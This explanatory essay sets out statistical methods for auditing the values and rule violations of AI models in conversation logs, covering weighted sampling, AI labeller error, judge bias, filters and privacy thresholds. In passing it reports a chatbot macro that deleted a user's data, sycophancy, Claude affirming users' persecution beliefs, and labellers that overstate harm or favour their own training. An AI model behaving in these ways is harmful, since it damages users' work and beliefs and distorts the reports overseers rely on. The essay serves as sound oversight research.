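### Searching where failures are likely

Auditors can find more failures by searching conversations that seem likely to contain them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then check whether the model had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

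Some of the violations would have been hard to recognise without the user's reaction. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user reported that all their data was gone. The method is less suited to detecting flattery, since a user who enjoys a sycophantic reply may give no sign that anything is wrong.

A targeted search does not measure prevalence, because it deliberately over-represents failures. But if the auditor knows the probability $\pi_i$ of selecting each conversation, weighting removes the distortion. With $N$ conversations in the frame and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

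$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

In a hypothetical log of a million conversations, 100,000 show worsening sentiment. Violations occur in 0.2 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the rest, so there are 200 + 900 = 1,100 in all. An auditor labels 50,000 conversations from each group. The selection probability is 1 in 2 in the first group and 1 in 18 in the second, so the auditor can expect to find 100 and 50 violations. The raw rate of 0.15 percent is too high because the sample overrepresents the first group. Counting each violation in the first group twice and each in the second 18 times gives 1,100 violations per million conversations, the correct rate of 0.11 percent.

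However, the weighted estimate is less precise than one from a plain random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that highly variable weights can reduce precision, and here a violation in the second group counts nine times as much as one in the first. The table compares this case with a hypothetical one in which the signal is much stronger. In the hypothetical case, a screening model flags 1 percent of conversations, and violations occur in 5 percent of those it flags and 0.005 percent of the rest. Each design labels 100,000 of the million conversations.

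| Signal | Design | Violations found | Standard error relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening sentiment | Random sample | 110 | 9% |
| Worsening sentiment | Half from flagged conversations | 150 | 11% |
| Strong screening model | Random sample | 55 | 13% |
| Strong screening model | All flagged conversations, 90,000 others | 505 | 4% |

A signal that only doubles the odds of a violation is useful for finding examples to read, but it does little to make an estimate of their prevalence more precise. Even if 10 percent of conversations show worsening sentiment, more than 80 percent of the violations are in the other 90 percent. A strong signal can cut the error in the estimate by two thirds.

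Every conversation must have some chance of selection. If the auditor labels only flagged conversations, the others have a selection probability $\pi_i$ of zero, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, prevents a related problem, extreme weights, by mixing ordinary test questions with failure-prone ones.

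When researchers can generate new replies, they can also sample in ways that produce more failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often. In one example, 1,024 replies contained 124 failures. One of the paper's two estimates weights each failure by how likely the target model was to write the same reply, but it can miss failures that the altered model rarely writes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and shift their sampling budget toward half-written replies that seem likely to end in failure. These methods could extend OpenAI's simulated deployments, and Williams and colleagues suggest extending them through skewed sampling with a correction.

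### Meng's identity

All these margins describe chance error within the logs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error that arises when the recorded part of a population is not a random part of it. Let $R$ be 1 for a conversation in the sampling frame and 0 for any other in the target population, and let $f$ be the share of the target that the frame holds. Then

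$$\bar y_{\text{frame}} - \bar y_{\text{target}} = \rho_{R,y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y$$

The first factor is the correlation between being in the frame and expressing the value, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is unrelated to the $\rho$ in the design effect. The second factor depends on how much of the target is missing, and the third is the value's standard deviation across the target. The identity holds however the data arose, because it only rewrites the difference between the two averages. That difference equals the covariance of $R$ and $y$ divided by $f$, and the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ and $\sigma_y$.

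A random sample of $n$ conversations from the whole target would have a typical error of about $\sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of random sample that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,y}^2}$$

If the frame holds 60 percent of the target and the correlation is 0.05, the effective sample size is 1.5 × 400 = 600. Suppose helpfulness appears in 23.4 percent of conversations in the frame. With a correlation of 0.05, it appears in about 19.2 percent of conversations outside the frame and 21.7 percent overall. The error is 1.7 points, more than ten times the simple margin.

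The coverage formula gives the same 1.7 points, but Meng's version also translates a selection problem into a sample size. It shows that even slight selection can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large election survey. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

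In the calculation that gives 600, the share $f$ must describe the stage at which selection occurs, which here is the step from all conversations to the logs, not the tiny fraction that an auditor later draws at random. A correlation of 0.05 is also less plausible for some values than for others. If a value appears in only 0.1 percent of the target and the frame holds 60 percent of the target, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.026, even if every conversation that expresses the value is in the frame.

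### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The US covid vaccination campaign provided an unusually clean test of survey accuracy, because the government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the count of adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 (points) |
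|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 |

In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people, although its margins of error were too small to see on a graph. The smallest survey's 95 percent intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

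The Facebook survey invited active users at random, but adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were under-represented among respondents by nearly 20 percentage points. The survey did not weight for education. The Census survey weighted for both education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still off by more than 10 points. Both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March the Facebook survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking.

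A small sample does not in itself make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos did well mainly because it recruited carefully, drawing its panel from postal addresses and giving tablets and internet access to people who had none.

A log audit has an advantage over the Facebook survey because nobody has to answer an invitation. A random draw can include any logged conversation, whether or not the user would have agreed to an interview. The risk is that the logs do not represent all of the model's conversations. As Meng points out, a sample contains no direct information about its own data defect correlation, since every conversation in it has an $R$ of 1. Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation for the vaccine survey from the official count of doses, but auditors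 of Claude's values have no comparable published benchmark.

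## How accurately can an AI model label values in conversations?

Even a perfectly random sample would give a wrong figure if the labelling model mislabelled the conversations in it. To estimate this measurement error, people have to read and label some of the conversations themselves, which is difficult when the conversations are private.

### How Huang and colleagues checked their labels

Six people checked the labels in *Values in the Wild*. They read conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research, not a random sample of the study's 700,000 conversations.

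The reviewers checked the subjectivity filter on 90 conversations. The filter rates each conversation from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective) and keeps those rated 3 or 4. It correctly kept or dropped 97.8 percent of them and gave exactly the right rating to 94.4 percent. In the main text, Huang and colleagues give 94 percent as the accuracy of the keep-or-drop decision, but this figure apparently refers to the exact rating. At an error rate of 2.2 percent, the filter would have wrongly kept or dropped about 16,000 of the 700,000 conversations.

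The reviewers checked the other labels on 80 conversations.

| Label | Judged correct | Number out of 80 | Reported 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values Claude stated or demonstrated | 98.8% | 79 | 3.3 |
| Values Claude explicitly stated | 98.8% | 79 | 3.3 |
| Values the user stated | 93.8% | 75 | 5.6 |
| Claude's response to the user's values | 90.0% | 72 | 6.7 |

Several different lists of values can fit the same conversation, so the reviewers' lists did not have to match the labelling model's exactly. The reviewers were asked to think of the values they would have chosen, check that the model's list covered them well, and check that its written reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation.

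The 98.8 percent is therefore the share of lists that a reviewer found acceptable. Approval shows that a list's labels are defensible, but not how many values the labelling model missed. The instruction to check coverage helps, but Huang and colleagues publish no count of missing values. A check on 80 conversations also provides almost no information about rare values, because a value that occurs in 0.04 percent of conversations has about a 3 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the 80.

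Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict. A lenient reviewer might accept nearly any sensible list, and readers can't tell whether this happened unless a second reviewer judges the same conversations.

The label for Claude's response to the user is the least reliable of the four, and the 3.0 percent rate of strong resistance depends on it. If the labelling model wrongly chose "strong resistance" in one in a hundred conversations where Claude did not strongly resist, about a third of the reported cases would be false. The reviewers found it hard to separate mild from strong support, and found that the labelling model often chose "strong support" when Claude had only written persuasive text for the user, such as a social media post. The reported 28.2 percent for strong support may therefore be too high.

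### Seeing the model's answer first

People who review a model's labels may also adopt them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about covid and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while others worked without suggestions.

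Schroeder and colleagues then used the people's labels to grade GPT-4. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect labeller scores 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the higher score came entirely from the change in the people's labels. The suggestions also changed the findings. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

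The experiment used crowdworkers and a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might be harder to sway. Huang and colleagues also asked their reviewers to think of their own values, which should reduce the effect. The experiment therefore gives good reason to suspect that the 98.8 percent is inflated, but we can't estimate from it by how much.

One remedy is to hide the model's labels until people have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, did this and still found the model's labels useful afterwards. They caught cases that annotators had overlooked, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!", said in Italian, which suggests a vegetarian speaker. In a values audit, reviewers could list the values in each conversation before seeing the model's list. Comparing the two would show which values the model missed and which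 it added, and a second reader could settle the disagreements.

### When does a user express a value?

Part of the difficulty is deciding which label is correct, and two figures from Huang and colleagues show how much this matters. They used the same model to label the same 308,210 subjective conversations with two different prompts. When prompted to list the values that users explicitly stated, the model found at least one in 45.1 percent of conversations. When prompted to label how Claude responded to the user's values, including those the user "expresses or strongly implies", it found user values in 64.3 percent.

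The figures from the two prompts differ by 19.2 percentage points, or about 59,000 conversations. This gap is about a hundred times the margin of sampling error for either figure, which is less than 0.2 points.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, who says the reunion should strengthen family bonds. Under the stricter prompt, "family bonds" counts as a value but "economic inclusivity" does not, because the user only alludes to the different costs. If the user had mentioned the costs but not family, the conversation might have counted under one prompt but not the other.

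Both figures can be right for their own definitions, but the choice of definition affects other results. The 4.7 percent rate of strong resistance in conversations with user values uses the looser definition. Under the stricter one, the rate could be as high as 6.7 percent, if every user whom Claude strongly resisted had stated a value explicitly.

### Questions that force an answer

In August 2026, Anthropic published its guidance for the outside researchers in its pilot. The guidance warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even one that contains little relevant evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might conclude that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations, on the reasoning that this suggests a preference for sitting still. If asked to criticise a conversation in which it behaved well, Claude will still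 find something to criticise.

Requiring a label for every conversation is especially misleading in a study of harm. If every available label describes a problem, the results will show problems everywhere, even if most conversations are ordinary. Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

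Even with such an option, the descriptions tend to overstate harm. Claude's prompt for describing groups of similar conversations includes an instruction to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude also tends to name an issue when it is unsure. As a result, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". This bias may be acceptable to a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real case, but it makes the descriptions a poor basis for estimating prevalence.

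Anthropic also cautions against relying on the accuracy figures from its original 2024 paper on the tool. In that paper, reviewers found that about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the group they were in, but the paper validated only descriptions of topics, not questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It is much easier to tell whether a conversation is about tax than whether Claude was sycophantic in it. *Values in the Wild* had its own validation, so its results don't depend on these figures.

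In Anthropic's July 2026 values study, Claude could mark any of the 339 values as absent, so it was not forced to choose one. A fixed list also keeps Claude from splitting one idea between labels such as "brevity" and "conciseness". But Claude has to make 339 judgments per conversation, and any of them could be wrong. If it marked absent values as present 1 percent of the time, it would add about three false values to each conversation. For comparison, Huang and colleagues found an average of four values per conversation.

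Random mistakes of this kind would mostly blur the differences between models. It would be more serious if Claude tended to mark similar values together, for instance by marking "encouragement" whenever it had marked "warmth". Anthropic built its four axes from values that occur together, so this tendency could partly create the axes.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

In both of Anthropic's values studies, a Claude model labelled replies by Claude models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness. They suggest that Claude may also be more accurate than other labellers because it may better understand the principles behind its own replies. Their prompts did not identify the assistant as Claude, but they note that it was often recognisable.

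Familiarity with Claude's principles might help a labelling model recognise that a reply which sets out several options, without recommending one, expresses respect for the user's autonomy. But it could also lead the model to label a merely vague reply the same way. The study defines values by what the replies show, so labels based on what Claude was trained to do would make the training look more successful than it was.

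Self-judging is less of a problem when comparing Claude models, provided the labelling errors are the same for each. If the labelling model overstates the warmth of every model's replies equally, the warmest model will still rank first. But in the July 2026 study, the labelling model, Sonnet 4.6, also labelled its own replies. It could plausibly use its own level of caution as the baseline, and so detect caution more readily in Opus 4.7's replies.

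Unequal errors can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. It measured a judge's quality with Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using a single set of error rates, the better model came out clearly worse in one comparison.

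Anthropic has some indirect evidence that its labels track real differences. Users of Claude.ai had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The study's results match both impressions. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect Sonnet 4.6's quirks as a judge, but impressions are better evidence of a difference's direction than of its size.

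A more direct test would be to have another developer's model label the same conversations. Anthropic could do this without sending private chats elsewhere by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Agreement between the two models would be encouraging but not conclusive, because AI models may make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone.

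### Total evaluation error

Messing offers a way to measure how much a result depends on the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. Several AI judges label the same items, each using several versions of the prompt, and a statistical model divides up the variation. In simplified form, the score that judge $m$ gives to item $i$ with prompt wording $v$ is

$$Y_{ivm} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \lambda_m + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + \epsilon_{ivm}$$

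Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\alpha_i$, $\phi_v$ and $\lambda_m$ are the effects of the item, the wording and the judge. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\lambda)_{im}$ is large when judges disagree about particular items, and $(\phi\lambda)_{vm}$ is large when a wording affects some judges more than others. The last term covers everything else. Messing's full model also includes repeated runs and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

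Averaging over $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $M$ judges gives an estimate with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\lambda}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\lambda}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi\lambda}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{NVM}$$

Labeling more items reduces only the terms with $N$ in the denominator. An audit that labels 300,000 conversations with one model and one prompt has $V = M = 1$, so its large sample does not reduce the error from the choice of model or prompt.

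Messing applied the full model to 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether AI models give unsafe replies. Each item paired a prompt with a reply from one of four models, and three AI judges decided whether the reply was safe. About 94 percent of the replies were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly on borderline cases.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
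| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |

If these shares held for a much larger sample, increasing the sample from 141 items to 300,000 would reduce the standard error by only a fifth to a quarter. Messing estimates that keeping the same 141 items but using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would nearly halve the error.

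Ignoring these sources of error also makes confidence intervals misleading. In a simulation based on comparisons between chatbots, Messing calculated ordinary 95 percent intervals using one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78 percent of the intervals contained the average across all judges and wordings.

The tiny share for prompt wording seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience in the 2026 pilot. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks because the tool is sensitive to phrasing. The company removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

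Both findings can hold because they concern different kinds of rewording. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the same rubric and answer format. The two prompts that yielded user values in 45.1 and 64.3 percent of conversations would not qualify. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models, wording and its interactions accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version did not meet Messing's requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance from wording and its interactions to 70 percent.

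Wording also matters more when there is only one judge. The average effect of wording across the three judges accounted for under 0.5 percent of the variance, but another 12.4 percent came from wordings that affected the judges differently. An audit with a single labelling model can't average out these differences. An auditor could estimate how wording affects that model's labels by having it label a few thousand conversations with several equivalent prompts.

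Messing's method measures reliability, which is how consistent the result is when the judge or prompt changes, but not whether the labels are correct. If every judge labels politeness as warmth, their labels will agree but be wrong.

### False detections of rare behaviour

To work out how mistakes affect an estimate of prevalence, an auditor needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labelling model detects. Specificity is the share of the other conversations that it correctly leaves unlabelled. If the true prevalence is $p$, then

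$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$$

The first product is the rate of correct detections, and the second is the rate of false detections. Suppose a labelling model has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, which would be excellent for judging behaviour.

| True prevalence | Observed rate | Share of detections that are false |
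|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |

In the last row, 30 of 300,000 conversations contain the behaviour. The model finds 27 of them but also flags about 300 conversations that don't contain it, so the observed rate is eleven times the true one and about nine in ten detections are false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a prevalence of

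$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity})+(1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

which is about 1 percent in this example. A labelling model with these error rates would therefore slightly undercount a common value like helpfulness while greatly exaggerating a rare one.

A high overall accuracy does not rule this out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge which accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it is bad at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way when the behaviour being labelled is rare. The labelling model in the last row labels about 99.9 percent of conversations correctly, but a model that never detected the behaviour would label about 99.99 percent correctly.

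False positives affect published estimates of rare harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's tool to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, counting those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found the most common severe type, the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A labelling model with 99.9 percent specificity would report a rate of one in a thousand even if there were no real cases.

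Sharma and colleagues describe specific patterns that would be hard to explain as labelling mistakes, such as Claude confirming users' elaborate beliefs that they are being persecuted. But the reported rate is reliable only if the labelling model wrongly flags far fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

False detections could also account for most appearances of some of the rarest values in *Values in the Wild*. This is possible even though the labelling model's specificity must have been above about 99.96 percent for any value that appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations.

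### Correcting the count with human labels

If the error rates are known, an auditor can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. Its denominator is Youden's $J$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to AI judges and assumes that $J$ is not zero. If $J$ were zero, the labels would contain no information about the true rate.

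The auditor estimates the labelling model's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with those that people give a small calibration sample. This works reasonably well for common values. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent for helpfulness, estimated from 400 conversations that people have labelled. The correction lowers the observed 23.4 percent to 21.6 percent. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, compared with 0.15 points for sampling alone.

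Labelling more conversations automatically would not reduce this margin, because nearly all of it comes from the 400 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot and then collecting more of whichever kind of example, positive or negative, contributes more to the uncertainty.

For rare behaviour, the correction is very sensitive to the estimate of specificity. In the example with an observed rate of 0.11 percent, a specificity of 99.9 percent gives the correct prevalence of 0.01 percent. If the auditor estimated specificity at 99.95 percent instead, the result would be more than six times too high. An estimate of 99.89 percent would give a prevalence below zero. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read about 380,000 conversations that do not contain the behaviour.

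People can establish a trustworthy minimum for the prevalence by reading the conversations that the model flagged. In the example there are about 327, and reading them all would reveal the 27 real cases. Looking for missed cases is much harder, because people would also have to read some of the unflagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found nothing, the rate among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 times the true prevalence, so they would not have a tight maximum.

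Both methods require someone to read the chats. When nobody may read the main sample, auditors must estimate the error rates on other conversations, such as those in WildChat or those that users submit as feedback. The true prevalence can differ between the two sets without harming the correction, but sensitivity and specificity must be the same. This is doubtful for feedback, because people may be more likely to submit a conversation when Claude did something striking, and striking behaviour is easier to label. It is also doubtful for WildChat, because some questions in Anthropic's pilot worked there but not on Claude's logs.

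Comparing models is harder still, because the labelling model may have different error rates for each. Fiedler recommends estimating the labelling model's quality separately for each model being compared before relying on one correction for all of them. To check the difference between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 this way, people would need to label readable conversations from each model.

Some labels can be checked against an outside record. METR, for example, had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would take without AI, and the estimates correlated with the times that developers had recorded in an earlier study. Nobody has a comparable record of the values in a conversation, so careful human readers are the best standard available. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for permission to have people read one of their conversations. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused,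 but Anthropic could at least run the labelling model on both groups' conversations and check whether it found the same values equally often in each.

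## What do filters, privacy thresholds and clustering remove or distort?

Even a conversation with the right labels can be missing from the published results or appear there in a different form. For example, a man might write to Claude in Japanese to ask for the symptoms of diabetes, then ask whether he should tell his elderly mother that he has it. Claude lists the symptoms, urges him to see a doctor, and weighs honesty towards his mother against sparing her worry. Claude expresses many values in this conversation, but a values audit could lose it at several points.

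### Filters and denominators

Huang and colleagues removed 391,790 of their 700,000 conversations, or 56 percent, because a smaller model judged them mainly factual. The filter's instructions give "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" as an example of a mostly objective question, so the filter would probably have removed the man's conversation if he had stopped there. It would also remove a request to explain why Paris became France's capital, but keep "Should I become a vegetarian?"

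Huang and colleagues reasoned that value judgments were highly unlikely to matter in the conversations they removed. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for questions about diabetes, where advice to see a doctor shows concern for the patient, or history, where Claude has to choose which causes to put first. Several of the study's most common values, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, also suit factual explanations at least as well as they suit personal advice. The filter may also remove some refusals, because its main test is whether the response can be verified against definitive standards, and a request for a poison recipe has a verifiable answer.

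Removing conversations also changes the denominator of every percentage. As in the coverage formula, the rate for the whole sample is a weighted average of the rates in the kept and dropped conversations. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0 percent of the conversations that the filter kept. The rate for the whole sample would be 1.3 percent if Claude never did so in the dropped conversations, and 1.9 percent if it did so in 1 percent of them.

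The filter also kept different shares of different models' conversations, which affects comparisons between them.

| Sample | Share kept | Strong resistance among kept | Strong resistance among all, if none in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 44.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.1% | 9.5% | 5.9% |

Opus resisted users about three times as often as the models in the main sample by the first measure, and four and a half times as often by the second. Opus's users may have asked it more personal questions. But the filter assesses both the user's requests and the model's replies, so a model's behaviour could also affect which of its conversations are kept. If one model answers the diabetes question with a bare list and another adds advice on living with the illness, the filter might keep only the second conversation.

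Denominators can also change when someone summarises a study. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted Claude.ai conversations into four tiers by how much was at stake. Of the conversations with an actionable task, 56 percent fell in the top two tiers. Including the 34 percent of all conversations that had no such task lowers the share to about 37 percent. Anthropic nevertheless describes the result as "over half of Claude conversations".

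### The AI Observatory

For some of its research on AI and the economy, Anthropic keeps only work-related conversations. The AI Observatory, a public platform launched in 2026 by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, can be used to test what such a filter removes. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review) that the platform combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025 and agreed to their collection.

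The project found that Anthropic's work-related filter would have dropped about 48 percent of the conversations, and that those conversations contained more sensitive content than the rest. Losing them would be serious for a values audit, because people who discuss sensitive matters often want advice about what they should do.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how people use AI for work, so its filter treats a conversation about a divorce as off topic. The filter wasn't meant for auditing values, and it causes an error only if someone uses the remaining conversations to describe how people use Claude in general or which values it expresses. Huang and colleagues selected subjective conversations instead, so the 48 percent figure doesn't apply to their study.

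The 48 percent also depends on the Observatory's mix of conversations, but the share may be similar in Claude's own traffic. Personal use and coursework together made up 54 percent of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's February 2026 sample.

Anka Reuel, who co-leads the Observatory, told Guo that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. Researchers can use the Observatory to examine how a company's filter behaves on conversations that outsiders can read, but not to check the company's figures for its own traffic. It also averages only about 470 conversations per model, too few to measure any one model's rarer values.

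### How Anthropic ran the 2026 pilot

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, outside groups chose the questions and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected and processed the data. The company chose the groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them. Work began in February. Each group designed its own study, tested its questions on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the questions, and its researchers ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each group, none of them from business customers.

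The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Their contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its methods. The groups remain free to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company.

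Testing on WildChat gave the groups only limited protection against bad questions. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations by hand and checked a model's answers against their labels. The model's answers matched 56 percent of the time at first, so they rewrote the questions until every answer matched. A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence, especially when the questions were rewritten to fit them. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 percent.

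Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff redacted or removed some of the clusters of open-ended answers.

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the question that Anthropic withdrew entirely because of its wording. Anthropic told each group which clusters it had changed and briefly explained why.

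Anthropic and the Stanford group describe the missing material differently. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues say Anthropic removed fewer than 5 percent of conversations for violating its usage policies, and that all their statistics describe the remaining conversations. A reader of the Stanford paper might therefore conclude that the data contain no misuse. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and Anthropic's staff made the redactions.

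Removing even a small share of conversations could change the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose Claude strongly resists users in 3 percent of all conversations, but in 30 percent of those in the clusters that Anthropic changed for Stanford. If every conversation in those clusters were removed, the rate in the rest would be 1.8 percent. This is close to a worst case, because staff can redact a cluster's description and still report its size.

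### Minimum group sizes

Because the tool's minimum group size is a fixed number of conversations and accounts, rare values disappear first. A value with a true rate of $p$ should appear in about $np$ of $n$ conversations, but the actual count varies by chance. If the minimum is $T$, the value appears in the results with probability

$$P(X \ge T), \qquad X \sim \text{Poisson}(np)$$

The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. The table assumes a minimum of 25 conversations and a sample the same size as Huang and colleagues' sample of subjective conversations.

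| True rate | Expected conversations | Chance of appearing in the results | Average count if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0032% | 10 | 0.005% | 26 |
| 0.0065% | 20 | 16% | 27 |
| 0.0097% | 30 | 84% | 32 |
| 0.013% | 40 | 99.6% | 40 |

The last column shows a second distortion. A value with an expected count of 20 appears only if chance has raised its count to at least 25, so its published rate is about a third too high on average. The minimum of 25 is illustrative but realistic. Huang and colleagues report values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most at about 0.01 percent, or roughly 31 conversations, so their minimum cannot have been much higher than that.

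Requiring a minimum number of accounts can hide values that are not rare. If all 200 conversations in which Claude expresses some value come from three people, the value disappears from the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When a value is missing from the results, an auditor can conclude only that it was too rare or came from too few people.

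Thresholds hide more as analysts divide the data more finely. Anthropic's July 2026 values study had about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. With a minimum of 25 conversations, an auditor could not see a value that appeared in less than 0.5 percent of a pairing's conversations. "Filial piety" might be visible across all the conversations but not among those in Japanese with Opus 4.7.

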